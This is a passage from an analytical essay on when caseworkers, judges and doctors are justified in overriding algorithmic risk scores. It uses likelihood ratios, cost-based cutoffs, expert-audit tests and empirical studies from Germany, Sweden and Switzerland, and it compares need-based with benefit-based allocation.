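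About 53% found a job, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 53% of the time. The differences in accuracy between the three sources were not statistically significant. Caseworkers got the overall share almost exactly right but were worse at picking out who would succeed. When the researchers set the algorithm's cutoff so that it was wrongly optimistic as often as the caseworkers, it identified 72% of the people who found work, compared with the caseworkers' 60%.

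The caseworkers had some information that the records lacked, but the job seekers had more, and this is the more important result for overrides. With the algorithm's forecast alone, $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a regression accounts for, was 0.084. Adding the caseworker's forecast raised it to 0.102, adding the job seeker's instead raised it to 0.130, and combining all three raised it to 0.140. *Predicting Re-Employment*, by the same researchers, likewise says in the abstract of its 2024 version that caseworkers' assessments add information "to a lesser extent".

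Accuracy improved less. The best rule from the combined regression predicted a job only if both the algorithm and the job seeker did, and it was right 66.2% of the time. The caseworker's opinion never changed the rule's prediction. The sample was too small to test this rule on new people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to caseworkers. They usually gave their view weeks before the survey, so the job seekers may have had newer information, such as an interview that went well. Caseworkers also gave only a yes or no. But in practice they often have to judge early. The results suggest that much of a caseworker's advantage would have to come from asking people about their prospects and listening to the answers.

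The three sources together still left 86% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may come from private information that nobody asked for. Much of it probably depends on things that hadn't happened yet, such as which employers would advertise and who else would apply. So even if the tool is often wrong, an adviser wouldn't necessarily have done better.

### Would more data close the gap?

Adding more data of the same kind doesn't seem to improve predictions much. Van den Berg and colleagues also gave the algorithm monthly work histories going back 25 years, which brought the number of variables to more than 1,800. Performance rose sharply over roughly the first 100 variables and then barely changed. Kuikka's *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* used Finland's population registers, which are among the richest anywhere, and still misclassified most of the unemployed people. Outcomes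 were also harder to predict for people whose parents had little education.

New kinds of data are more promising, including the notes that caseworkers already write, which older tools mostly couldn't use. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could extract useful information from notes at a large Canadian child welfare agency. Each family had a service plan with agreed activities, such as anger management for a parent. The model classified 6,031 notes from 100 cases by whether each one showed work on an activity in the plan. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the hard ones.

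They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80% of the notes, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so $\kappa$ was 0.60. It fell to 0.40 for cases lasting 233 to 387 days, where the model wrongly marked 47% of the irrelevant notes as relevant. For the longest cases, $\kappa$ was 0.47.

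Some of these errors look fixable. The model missed a note about a psychiatric admission because it failed to recognize the hospital's acronym or the name of a legal form. It also confused one parent's actions with another's because the researchers had removed names for privacy. They used a small version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, because it could run within the agency without sending confidential notes to an outside company. Much stronger models now exist, and one with access to the names and a glossary would probably do much better.

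A better model wouldn't remove every disagreement. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's staff could see arguments for and against counting that as progress. The test concerned progress on a plan, so it doesn't show whether adding notes to a risk score would improve its predictions.

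Whether more data can replace an adviser's private information depends on the kind of information. An agency could start recording some of it, such as caring duties. An employment service could also ask job seekers to estimate their own chances, which was the most valuable addition in the German study. Earlier research cited by Petersen and colleagues found that caseworkers wanted help predicting how long medical records would take to arrive. Such predictions would directly address one cause of wrong categories.

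Other information would change if the agency tried to collect it. The German job seekers spoke to an independent survey company that promised them confidentiality. Van den Berg and colleagues advise against having caseworkers or other agency staff ask the same question, because people may give the answer they think is expected or one that serves their interests. Someone who could lose benefits for seeming unmotivated has a good reason to sound hopeful. A mother might tell a caseworker she trusts about her partner's drinking, but not if she knew it would raise her family's score for years. The Danish caseworkers, who already left their frankest judgments out of the file, would probably leave out more if a model were going to read it.

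Administrative records also leave out information that doesn't exist yet when the tool computes the score. In the longest Canadian cases, the share of notes related to the plan fell in the second half, as new problems displaced the plan's goals. For example, a plan might call for better communication between a parent and child, but then the parent is placed under house arrest and can't visit. The agency formally reviews plans every six months, but caseworkers respond to such changes well before then. Rerunning the score more often would shorten the delay, but someone would still have to learn the new fact and enter it. If Marta's employment service added a field for caring duties, her adviser would be the one filling it in at the interview.

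## When is private information strong enough to justify an override?

Advisers will keep meeting facts that nobody planned for, however many fields an agency adds to its forms. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often, and American bail judges seem to do this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges with poor override records detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant faced a new charge of serious violence, even though that case had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk.

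Some of Meehl's contemporaries thought that statistical formulas didn't apply to individuals. Meehl quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that the estimate for a particular boy may change once we know more about him. But until we learn something relevant, 80% is the best estimate. The fact that everyone is unique isn't relevant, because it is equally true of those who reoffend and those who don't. The practical question is how relevant a new fact has to be to justify an override.

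### How strong the fact has to be

Suppose that the tool predicts the right outcome and that its risk scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people who score 0.30 go on to have the outcome. (The case for an override is different if the tool predicts the wrong outcome, or if the people at highest risk aren't the ones a programme would help most.) Let $p$ be the person's score and $t$ the cutoff above which the agency acts.

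An adviser now learns a fact $z$ that the tool lacks. Its likelihood ratio compares how common the fact is in two groups of people who all have this same score:

$$LR = \frac{P(z \mid \text{outcome},\, p)}{P(z \mid \text{no outcome},\, p)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the fact is equally common in both groups, so it shouldn't change the prediction at all.

The rest is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 0.30 is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. To get the new risk $p'$, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

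$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = LR \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The agency wants to act when $p'$ is above $t$, which is the same as saying that the new odds are above $t/(1-t)$. Rearranging gives the rule:

$$LR > \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the tool recommends no action, a new fact justifies acting only when its likelihood ratio is above the right-hand side. If the tool recommends action, a new fact justifies holding back only when its likelihood ratio is below the right-hand side.

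Tomas is an invented job seeker whose employment service predicts his risk of long-term unemployment. A higher score means a higher risk here, unlike in Sweden. His score is 0.30 and the cutoff for a programme is 0.50, so the tool doesn't recommend one. An override needs a ratio above $1 \times 0.70/0.30$, or 2.33.

At the interview, the adviser might learn that Tomas has a new caring duty, or might notice that he is nervous. Suppose that 40% of the people with his score who stay unemployed have a caring duty, against 10% of those who find work. For a nervous manner, the figures are 50% and 40%. Among 100 people with a score of 0.30, we would then see the following:

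| | Caring duty | Nervous manner |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 30 who stay unemployed | 12 | 15 |
| Among the 70 who find work | 7 | 28 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.25 |
| Risk for someone with this fact | 12 of 19, or 63% | 15 of 43, or 35% |
| What the adviser should do | Override | Defer |

The adviser is right that nervous clients stay unemployed more often, but most nervous clients with this score find work. The adviser could easily remember the 15 who came back month after month and forget the 28 who left the caseload. This may be one reason why people too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact decisive enough to justify an override.

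The same fact can justify an override for one person and not for another. With the cutoff still at 0.50, someone who scores 0.45 needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.22, so even a nervous manner would just be enough. Someone who scores 0.10 needs a ratio of 9, so a caring duty wouldn't be enough.

Marta's caring duty might not have been enough to justify an override either. Her score was 0.6 against a cutoff of 0.2, on a scale where higher scores mean better job prospects. The Swedish score isn't strictly a probability, but treating it as one gives her a 40% risk of not finding work, and her agency offers programmes only above 80%. To pass that cutoff, the ratio would have to exceed $4 \times 1.5$, or 6. A caring duty with a ratio of 4 raises her risk only to 73%. Her adviser could reply that full-time care for someone who had a stroke three weeks ago is much worse for a job search than the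 average caring duty. That may well be true, and any debate about the override should focus on it.

### Facts that the score already reflects

The ratio compares people *with the same score*, a condition that is easy to forget. Suppose Tomas tells his adviser that he spent two years out of work after a factory closed. Long gaps predict unemployment, so she raises her estimate of his risk. But the tool had already used the gap, which was in its registers, to produce the 0.30, so she has counted it twice. Everyone with an identical record has the same gap, so its ratio is 1.

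Partial double counting is harder to spot. Suppose depression is three times as common among all job seekers who stay unemployed as among those who find work. The tool has no field for depression, but it records past sick leave and short-lived jobs, which often go with it. Among people with the same score, depression might therefore be only 1.4 times as common in those who stay unemployed. An adviser who used the ratio of 3 would put Tomas's risk at 56% and override the tool. The correct ratio of 1.4 gives 37.5%, so she should defer. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) allows for this overlap in its model of algorithmic advice, where the decision-maker may know none, some or all of what the algorithm uses.

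Private facts can overlap with each other too. If Tomas is a carer and also seems exhausted, the adviser can't simply multiply the two ratios, because caring is probably why he is exhausted.

An adviser can guard against some of this by checking the list of inputs before she overrides. But she can't learn from the list how much of the effect of depression the score has picked up indirectly. Somebody has to compare outcomes among people with similar scores to find that out.

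### Where the cutoff comes from

The cutoff depends on how bad the two possible errors are. Let $c_m$ be the cost of missing someone who needed the programme and $c_w$ the cost of wasting a place on someone who would have found work anyway. For a person with risk $q$, the expected cost of doing nothing is $q\,c_m$, and the expected cost of acting is $(1-q)\,c_w$. Acting is better when

$$q > \frac{c_w}{c_w + c_m} = t$$

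McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same expression for a manager who might hire a bad worker or turn away a good one. A cutoff of 0.50 gives the two errors equal weight.

In child protection, the two kinds of error are not equally bad. If a county thinks that missing a case of abuse is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, its cutoff should be 0.10. A screener who wants to investigate a family with a score of 0.05 then needs a fact that is only about 2.1 times as common in families with abuse as in families without it. A screener who wants to close a case with a score of 0.30 needs reassurance that is nearly four times as common in families without abuse as in families with it. For these two families, then, calling off a visit requires stronger evidence than ordering one.

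Advisers sometimes disagree with the cutoff itself. An adviser who thinks her agency worries too much about wasted places may put more people on programmes without having any private information about them. If she is right, the agency should change the cutoff for everyone, not only for her clients.

### Judging many overrides together

Nobody can tell from one case whether an override was sensible, since 37% of carers like Tomas find work anyway. Over many cases there is a simple check. Suppose that advisers make $n$ overrides towards action, and $k$ of those people would have had the predicted outcome if the agency had left them alone. Compared with following the tool, the overrides save $k\,c_m$ and waste $(n-k)\,c_w$. They do more good than harm when

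$$\frac{k}{n} > t$$

That is, the share who turn out to have the predicted outcome must be above the cutoff.

Suppose one adviser puts 19 carers on a programme, all with scores of 0.30, and a colleague does the same for 43 nervous clients. Without the programme, 12 of the carers and 15 of the nervous clients would have stayed unemployed. Across the office, that makes 27 of 62, or 44%. This is well above the 30% implied by the scores, so the advisers picked out people at higher than average risk for their score. But it is below the 50% cutoff, so the office would have done better to follow every recommendation. It would have done better still to keep the overrides for carers and drop the rest.

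For this check, the agency can't just count how many of the 62 end up unemployed, because the programme may help some of them find work. It needs to estimate how many would have been unemployed without the programme, perhaps from similar clients whose advisers noticed the same thing but followed the recommendation.

### Testing whether advisers know something useful

Before it looks at individual reasons for overrides, an agency may want to know whether its advisers have any useful information. Comparing their accuracy with the tool's won't settle this, because advisers who predict worse than the tool may still know something it doesn't take into account. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical experts who both predict worse than a formula. One uses the formula's inputs clumsily and adds nothing. The other is just as clumsy but also draws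 on a private signal that the formula lacks, and so has useful information to add.

Their test tells the two apart by comparing people whose recorded inputs are identical. Any formula that uses only those inputs must treat such people alike, so an expert who can still tell which of them will have the outcome must be using other information. The researchers match people into pairs, randomly swap the expert's two decisions within each pair, and recount the errors, repeating this 1,000 times. If the expert has no extra information, the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones.

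In one study, doctors decided whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, and their decisions were compared with a standard risk score based on nine inputs. The doctors were right for 55% of patients, against 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1, and both caught nearly all the patients who needed hospital care. Yet the doctors clearly had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2. A doctor might, for example, have asked whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. The doctors were less accurate than the rule largely because they admitted 86% of patients when about 42% needed hospital care, which reflects a very cautious cutoff more than a lack of information.

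Identical inputs become rare when a tool has dozens of them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group people whom the available algorithms can't usefully tell apart, even if their records differ. Formally, a group $S$ qualifies if every algorithm $f$ in the class under consideration has almost no relationship with the outcome $Y$ inside it:

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

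Here $X$ is the recorded data and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. If the expert's judgment $\hat{Y}$ still predicts the outcome within the group, it contains information that those algorithms miss. A simple regression on the expert's judgment within the group provably has a mean squared error at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y} \mid X \in S)^2 - 2\alpha$ lower than that of any of those algorithms.

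They applied this test to 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But they could help with the 148 patients (29.6%) for whom all eight algorithms detected a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in that group, but missed 16% of the real cases. The radiologists saw only the X-rays and read them differently from the algorithms, so this wasn't private information of the kind in the example of Marta's father. The test can't distinguish between having information that the algorithm lacks and making better use of information that it has, and a better algorithm might remove the second advantage.

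Passing the test isn't enough to justify overrides. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted the same emergency patients into seven groups that simple algorithms couldn't split further. The doctors' decisions were informative within groups, but adding them to the predictions cut the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which wasn't statistically significant. A rule that consulted doctors only in the group where their information was most useful, and automated the other 86% of decisions, cut the admission rate among patients who didn't need hospital care from 77.0% to 53.6%. It caught 97.4% of the patients who did need hospital care, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. Like the systems that learn when to defer, this approach can identify groups in which an expert's opinion tends to be useful, but not the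 individuals whose circumstances the algorithm misses.

The German caseworkers look similar, since their forecasts added a little information but never changed the best combined rule's prediction. Van den Berg and colleagues also gave the caseworkers' assessments to the algorithm as an extra input, and its accuracy stayed at about 65%. A caseworker's bare yes or no was usually too weak to overturn a recommendation. It might have been stronger when the caseworker had a particular reason, but the data don't separate those cases.

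An employment service that wants to run such a test should ask its advisers for forecasts, as the German agency did, because the test assumes that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome. That is roughly true when a doctor decides whether to admit a patient and a different specialist later judges whether the bleeding needs treatment, but not when an adviser decides whether to send someone on a training course.

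### A few chosen facts against many standard ones

An adviser can ask about whatever seems important for a particular person, while a tool collects the same inputs from everyone. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) models how much that flexibility is worth. A human evaluator sees a small share of the possible facts about a person, but those facts can be the ones that help that person most. The algorithm sees a larger share, fixed in advance. In this model, the expected benefit of choosing the facts shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows.

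This is surprising, because more facts also means more to choose from. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no facts and the human sees two. There are 211 ways to pick two or fewer. But each choice leaves 18 facts unknown, and so 262,144 possible kinds of people whom the evaluator has to average over. Averages over so many kinds of people hardly differ from one another, so even the best choice of two facts doesn't move the estimate much. In one of their examples, the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%. With as few as 14 facts in total, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should already prefer the algorithm. (Someone whose pay depends on the evaluation and who dislikes risk should prefer the human, because an evaluation based on less information varies less.)

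The result depends on the strong assumption that nobody knows beforehand which unusual facts matter or in which direction. That assumption doesn't hold for a broken leg or a family history of stroke. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Telling the doctor can be very valuable, however many other facts there are. Context can also stay valuable when only a few facts matter and a conversation can cover them all, or when one fact changes the meaning of another, as when an employer learns that an applicant with an arrest record is an environmental activist.

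The model also compares a human working alone with an algorithm working alone, and it leaves out information that the algorithm could never have. An adviser who sees the tool's recommendation can start from the score and adjust it, rather than choosing between her two facts and the tool's 26. So the result counts mainly against overrides based on a feeling that something about the person is unusual.

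### Who works out the ratio?

Few advisers could say whether a caring duty is twice or four times as common among people who stay unemployed as among those who don't. They rarely hear what happened to old clients, and those they do hear about are often the ones who came back. If the rule needs numbers that advisers don't have, it may seem useless at the interview.

The agency can instead count outcomes for each type of reason. Advisers would tick a short list of facts at every interview, including those where they follow the recommendation, because a list of overrides alone doesn't show how often the same fact applied to people who went on to find work. Suppose the agency finds 200 carers with scores near 0.30 who got no programme, and 120 of them stayed unemployed. Their risk is 60%, or odds of 1.5. Dividing by the original odds of 0.43 gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so the agency can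 tell advisers that a caring duty is normally a good enough reason to override at this score. Comparing people with similar scores also avoids double counting.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 120 of 200, the true risk is probably between 53% and 67%, above the 50% cutoff. With 12 of 20, it could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and the agency would have learned very little. Carers who got no programme may also differ from those who did, if advisers had already picked out the worst cases for the programme. And once staff know that "caring duty" justifies an override, some will record it for clients whose caring duties are trivial, much as the Wisconsin caseworkers adjusted their scores.

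Some facts are too rare to count, so the adviser has to use her own judgment. She only needs to decide whether the ratio is clearly above the threshold. If Tomas starts six months of chemotherapy next week, she doesn't need a table to know that the ratio is more than 2.33.

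## What if the people most at risk are not those who would benefit most?

Under the likelihood-ratio rule, Tomas's chemotherapy is reason enough to put him on a programme. But he would miss most of a job search course and somebody else would go without the place, so the override would help nobody even though his adviser's prediction would be right.

The rule fails here because it treats high risk as a reason to act, which only makes sense if acting helps. When places are short, an agency can give them to the people at highest risk without the service (needs-based allocation) or to the people whose outcomes the service would improve most (benefit-based allocation). A tool that predicts who will stay unemployed gives needs-based recommendations, however accurate it is. Rambjer describes the Swedish employment service as having both aims, because it must put people at high risk first and also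 raise overall employment.

### When need and benefit point to the same people

Let $y_0$ be a person's chance of finding work without a programme and $y_1$ the chance with one. The risk of not finding work without the programme is $1-y_0$, and the effect of the programme is $\gamma = y_1 - y_0$.

Ana, Ben and Carla are invented job seekers who could all take a job search course. Ana speaks little of the local language and has a bad back, and a course on CV writing won't change either. Ben has useful skills but keeps applying for the wrong jobs. Carla will probably find work whatever happens.

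| | Risk without the course | Risk with the course | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Ben | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Carla | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Without the course, we would expect 1.30 of the three to find work. If there is one place, allocating it by a perfect risk score would mean choosing Ana, which would raise the expected number to 1.32. Choosing Ben would raise it to 1.55. If there are two places, allocating them by risk score would mean choosing Ana and Ben, but choosing Ben and Carla would have the largest total effect.

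The two rankings select the same people, however many places there are, only if the effect rises with risk. If the course cut Ana's risk by 25 points, Ben's by 15 and Carla's by 5, the agency could rank by risk and also get the largest effect. But if even one person would gain more than someone at higher risk, the rankings will select different people for some number of places, and the agency will have to choose which ranking to follow.

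Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as a weighted sum of need and benefit:

$$\alpha(1-y_0) + (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, for an agency that cares only about benefit, to 1, for one that cares only about need. Giving Ana a place is worth more than giving Ben one if $\alpha$ is above about 0.43. Rambjer concludes that an agency with both aims can't do best by ranking on risk unless the effect rises steadily with risk. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because an agency with $\alpha = 0.6$ would rank Ana, Ben and Carla in order of risk. Fewer people would find jobs as a result, but the agency might think that worthwhile.

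In some settings, an intervention almost automatically has the largest effect on the people most at risk. Detaining a defendant before trial prevents new offences outside jail, and it prevents more of them when the defendant is riskier. (Detention also does harm that a risk score doesn't measure, such as the loss of a job.) In employment programmes, higher risk doesn't automatically mean a larger effect. The studies that Rambjer cites mostly find larger effects for people at higher risk, but they compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median. Such averages are little help in comparing two people near the cutoff, where advisers most often have to choose.

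### An early tool that predicted benefit

An agency could try to predict the programme's effect instead of the risk, but this is harder because every past job seeker either went on the programme or didn't, so no file shows both outcomes. Designers need a randomised experiment, or records detailed enough to account for how advisers chose whom to send.

About twenty years ago, Switzerland tried a system that predicted how each unemployed person would do under each available programme and suggested the best one (*Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, 2007). Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, gave it to a random half of the advisers in several employment offices. All the advisers kept full discretion. The sample contained 35,390 job seekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. J-PAL's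 title refers to the people who need programmes most, but its summary is about reaching those who would benefit most.

Employment didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but the advisers largely ignored the suggestions, so the trial couldn't show whether following them would have left job seekers better off.

### How Swedish advisers used their discretion

The Swedish tool predicts only risk, which leaves any judgment about benefit to the adviser. Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 advisers in 2022. Job seekers couldn't choose their adviser. They booked an open slot online, the service assigned the slots to advisers in no particular order, and job seekers could see a different adviser at their next meeting. Rambjer confirmed that advisers who often overrode the tool saw a similar mix of people to those who rarely did, by age, sex, education, country of birth and earlier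 unemployment.

These advisers also did little for job seekers besides assign them, because contractors ran the job search assistance and a separate unit checked whether people were applying for jobs. If one adviser's clients did better than another's, the assignments are the most likely reason.

Advisers overrode 13.5% of the tool's recommendations. When it recommended Independent Search, they put about 9% of those people on a programme. When it recommended a programme, they sent 54% to Independent Search. Overall, the tool recommended programmes for 9% of job seekers, and advisers put 12.6% on them.

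Near the cutoff, the recommendation seems to have made no difference to advisers' decisions. The tool recommended Independent Search to almost everyone just above the cutoff and to nobody just below it, yet advisers assigned the two groups to programmes at about the same rate.

One weakness is that the agency's data don't record assignments, so Rambjer mostly had to infer them from whether the person started a programme within three months. If the tool recommended a language course and the adviser agreed, but the person found a job before the course began, the case would count as an override.

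### Did the places go to the people who needed them?

To measure how well the assignments followed need, Rambjer calculated the share of people each adviser sent to Independent Search who found full-time work within six months. She calls this the conditional employment rate. Suppose 55 out of 100 job seekers would find work without help, and their adviser has 13 places to offer. If all the places go to people who wouldn't have found work, 55 of the other 87 will get a job, or 63%. If the adviser assigns the places at random, the rate will be about 55%. For a fixed number of places, a higher rate means more places went to people who needed them.

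Rambjer then reconstructed what would have happened without overrides. For each adviser, she found the cutoff at which the tool would have sent the same share of people to Independent Search, and estimated how that group would have done. Some of them had gone on programmes instead, so she had to estimate their missing outcomes from differences between advisers. Missing outcomes of this kind are known as the selective labels problem, which the next section discusses.

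The advisers' conditional employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool's, and only about 20% of advisers beat the tool. The advisers still did 0.5 points better than chance, compared with 1.8 points for the tool.

A lead of 1.3 points is small, but the tool was poor and relied heavily on postcodes. When staff checked case files by hand, 20% to 25% contained a note about a job or full-time studies that was missing from the registers used to train the tool. Raising the cutoff with time unemployed also weakened the ranking. With the original score and a single cutoff, the tool would have beaten chance by 2.8 points, and fewer than 5% of advisers would have beaten the tool. The model that replaced it is more accurate, and advisers no longer need a committee's approval for any override, so these results may not describe the agency's current practice.

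### Bad predictions or different aims?

The lower rate has at least two possible explanations: the advisers predicted badly, or they were trying to do something other than serve the neediest. To distinguish between these, Rambjer examined the reasons that advisers had to record when they moved someone out of job search assistance. She read and sorted the 3,161 reasons by hand, as most were typed in the advisers' own words. The table compares people sent to Independent Search for each reason with the estimated average for all job seekers without a programme, which was 55.6%.

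| Recorded reason | People | Found full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Already working a little, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points above average |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points above average |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points below average |
| Already gets help from a body that employers and unions fund | 295 | 16.5 points below average |
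| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points below average |

The most common reason is private information of the simplest kind: the job seeker had a job lined up and the tool didn't know.

The 502 people with a "good chance of finding work" matter most for understanding the advisers' aims, because the adviser was explicitly making a prediction about them. About 62% of them found work, which was better than average. Rambjer argues that they should have done worse than average if bad prediction explained the whole shortfall. She infers that the advisers must also have had other aims, most plausibly benefit. Child-protection screening teams also seem to weigh benefit, as a later section describes.

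I don't think the first step of this argument is secure.

An adviser can predict better than chance but worse than the tool, and her overrides would then lower the rate even if she cared only about need. The evidence is also limited. Despite the 502 cases, Rambjer had only 69 overrides with this reason when she compared advisers who beat the tool with those who didn't. About 56% of the first group's job seekers found work, compared with 35% of the second's, so neither group clearly did better than average. However, people recommended for job search assistance had usually been out of work for at least six months, so the average for all job seekers is a demanding comparison.

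The table also suggests that some decisions reflect the agency's criteria or a person's refusal, rather than bad prediction or a preference for those who would benefit most. Under the criteria, people who sit on a company's board or already get help elsewhere don't qualify for a programme, and the tool has no input for either fact. These people did badly on their own, so an adviser who applies the criteria and sends them to Independent Search lowers her rate. The agency treats the criteria as guidelines, though, so advisers may have had some choice. When someone declines a programme, an adviser can assign them anyway and leave another unit to decide on a sanction, but if she respects the refusal, she isn't predicting that the person will be fine.

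### Did the overrides raise employment?

If advisers had succeeded in shifting help from some of the clients most in need to those who would benefit more, total employment should have risen. Rambjer compared the clients of advisers who overrode often with the clients of those who rarely did. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share in full-time work after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months, the estimated drop was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, though she had 12-month data for fewer than half of the cases. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

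Rambjer found that the drop came mostly from who the advisers put on courses, and less from their putting more people on them. Some short-term loss is normal, because people on a course have less time to look for work, but the estimate shrank only slightly when she left out people who were still on a programme.

A year may still be too short to judge. *What Works for the Unemployed?* is a Danish study that also relies on near-random assignment to caseworkers. Among people who got classroom training only because of the caseworker they happened to see, training raised employment by 29% two years after they lost their jobs. If Swedish advisers were choosing people for training with similar effects, much of the gain would come after Rambjer's data end.

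She thinks the advisers tried to favour people who would benefit, but misjudged who those people were or expected too much of the programmes. The records show what happened to the job seekers much more clearly than what the advisers intended. They are evidence against the idea that these overrides increased employment within a year.

Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* that counsellors in Flanders do appear to have valuable private information. But knowing that someone is discouraged, for example, doesn't tell an adviser whether a course would help, because she rarely sees how similar people do without one.

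The Swedish advisers who beat the tool were no more experienced than the others. They overrode it slightly less often, mainly because they moved fewer clients into programmes against its recommendation (about 5% of all their clients, compared with 9% for the other advisers). More of their clients were in full-time work after six months (43% compared with 38%), but this is partly because Rambjer had sorted the advisers by how many of their Independent Search clients found work.

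### Immigrants and natives

The overrides also changed which groups got the places. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Advisers assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to them, which narrowed the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 2.6.

Rambjer regards most of the original gap as a bias against natives. By her definition, a group whose members are 10% less likely to find work should get about 10% more places per person. Immigrants had worse prospects on average, but a gap of about 7 percentage points remained after she adjusted for that.

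This definition may be too strict for a tool that selects only the 9% with the worst prospects. If one group's prospects are slightly worse on average, its share of people with very poor prospects can be several times as large as the other group's. Even a purely needs-based tool with perfect predictions could then fail Rambjer's test. Her result shows that the tool gave immigrants more places than their average prospects would suggest, but not that the extra places went to people who didn't need them.

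The extra places for natives don't seem to have helped them find work. For natives, going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment after six months by about 1.6 points. Rambjer found no significant effect for immigrants, but there were fewer of them and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of the same size. An agency that cares about equal access might accept lower employment, but it should first check whether the gap reflects unequal treatment or a difference in need.

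### When overrides are scarce

An adviser who can tell who would benefit may still not be able to act on it every time, because places are limited and a manager may object if she departs from policy too often. Pokharel and colleagues model an adviser who has a fixed number of overrides and must decide when to use them.

In each period, two households want one place. The default gives it to the household that is worse off. The adviser knows how much each would gain from the place. If the worse-off household would gain $I_m$ and the better-off one $I_M$, the gain from an override is

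$$\Delta = \max(0,\; I_M - I_m)$$

If benefit always rose with need, $\Delta$ would always be zero and the adviser would never have a reason to override. The model assumes benefit and need are unrelated, so the better-off household would gain more in half of cases.

Let $W(\tau,k)$ be the most that the adviser can expect to add, compared with always following the default, when she has $\tau$ periods left (including this one) and $k$ overrides. She can follow the default and keep her overrides, or take $\Delta$ now and go on with one fewer:

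$$W(\tau,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{W(\tau-1,k),\; \Delta + W(\tau-1,k-1)\}\right]$$

$W$ is zero when she has no periods or no overrides left. Starting from the last period and working backwards gives all the other values, a method known as dynamic programming. The adviser should override when

$$\Delta > W(\tau-1,k) - W(\tau-1,k-1)$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, what the override would be worth if she saved it. It tends to fall as time runs out and is lower when she has plenty of overrides left.

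### Two periods and one override

Suppose the adviser has one override and two periods, and each household's gain from a place follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so larger gains are rarer.

In the second period she has nothing to save for, so she overrides whenever $\Delta$ is positive. That happens half the time, and with exponential gains, $\Delta$ then averages 1. An override saved for the second period is therefore worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so her first-period threshold is 0.5.

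The chance that the first-period gain exceeds 0.5 is

$$0.5 \times e^{-0.5} \approx 0.303$$

So she overrides in the first period about 30% of the time. She saves the override the other 70% of the time and uses it in half of those cases, so she overrides in the second period about 35% of the time and never overrides in the remaining 35%. Her expected total gain is about 0.80, compared with 0.75 if she had overridden at the first chance to do any good.

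If every household's gain were ten times larger, the value of saving the override would also rise tenfold, and the threshold would go from 0.5 to 5. A gain above 5 would then be as likely as a gain above 0.5 was before, so she would still override in the first period about 30% of the time.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for any number of periods and overrides, multiplying all the gains by the same factor or adding the same amount to each leaves the override rate unchanged. The rate depends on the shape of the distribution, especially on how often very large gains occur. They also simulated two periods with lognormal gains, which are skewed towards a few high values. The adviser overrides in the first period 32% of the time when the skew is mild, but only 20% of the time when it is strong, because waiting for an exceptional case is then more worthwhile. With 20 periods and five overrides,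 an adviser who faces very rare, very large gains saves most of her overrides until near the end.

A manager therefore can't judge the stakes from how often advisers override the tool. An office may override rarely because it trusts the tool or because it is saving its overrides for emergencies. In the model, the last overrides of a budget year also tend to be the least valuable. In the exponential example, an override gains 1.5 on average in the first period and 1 in the second.

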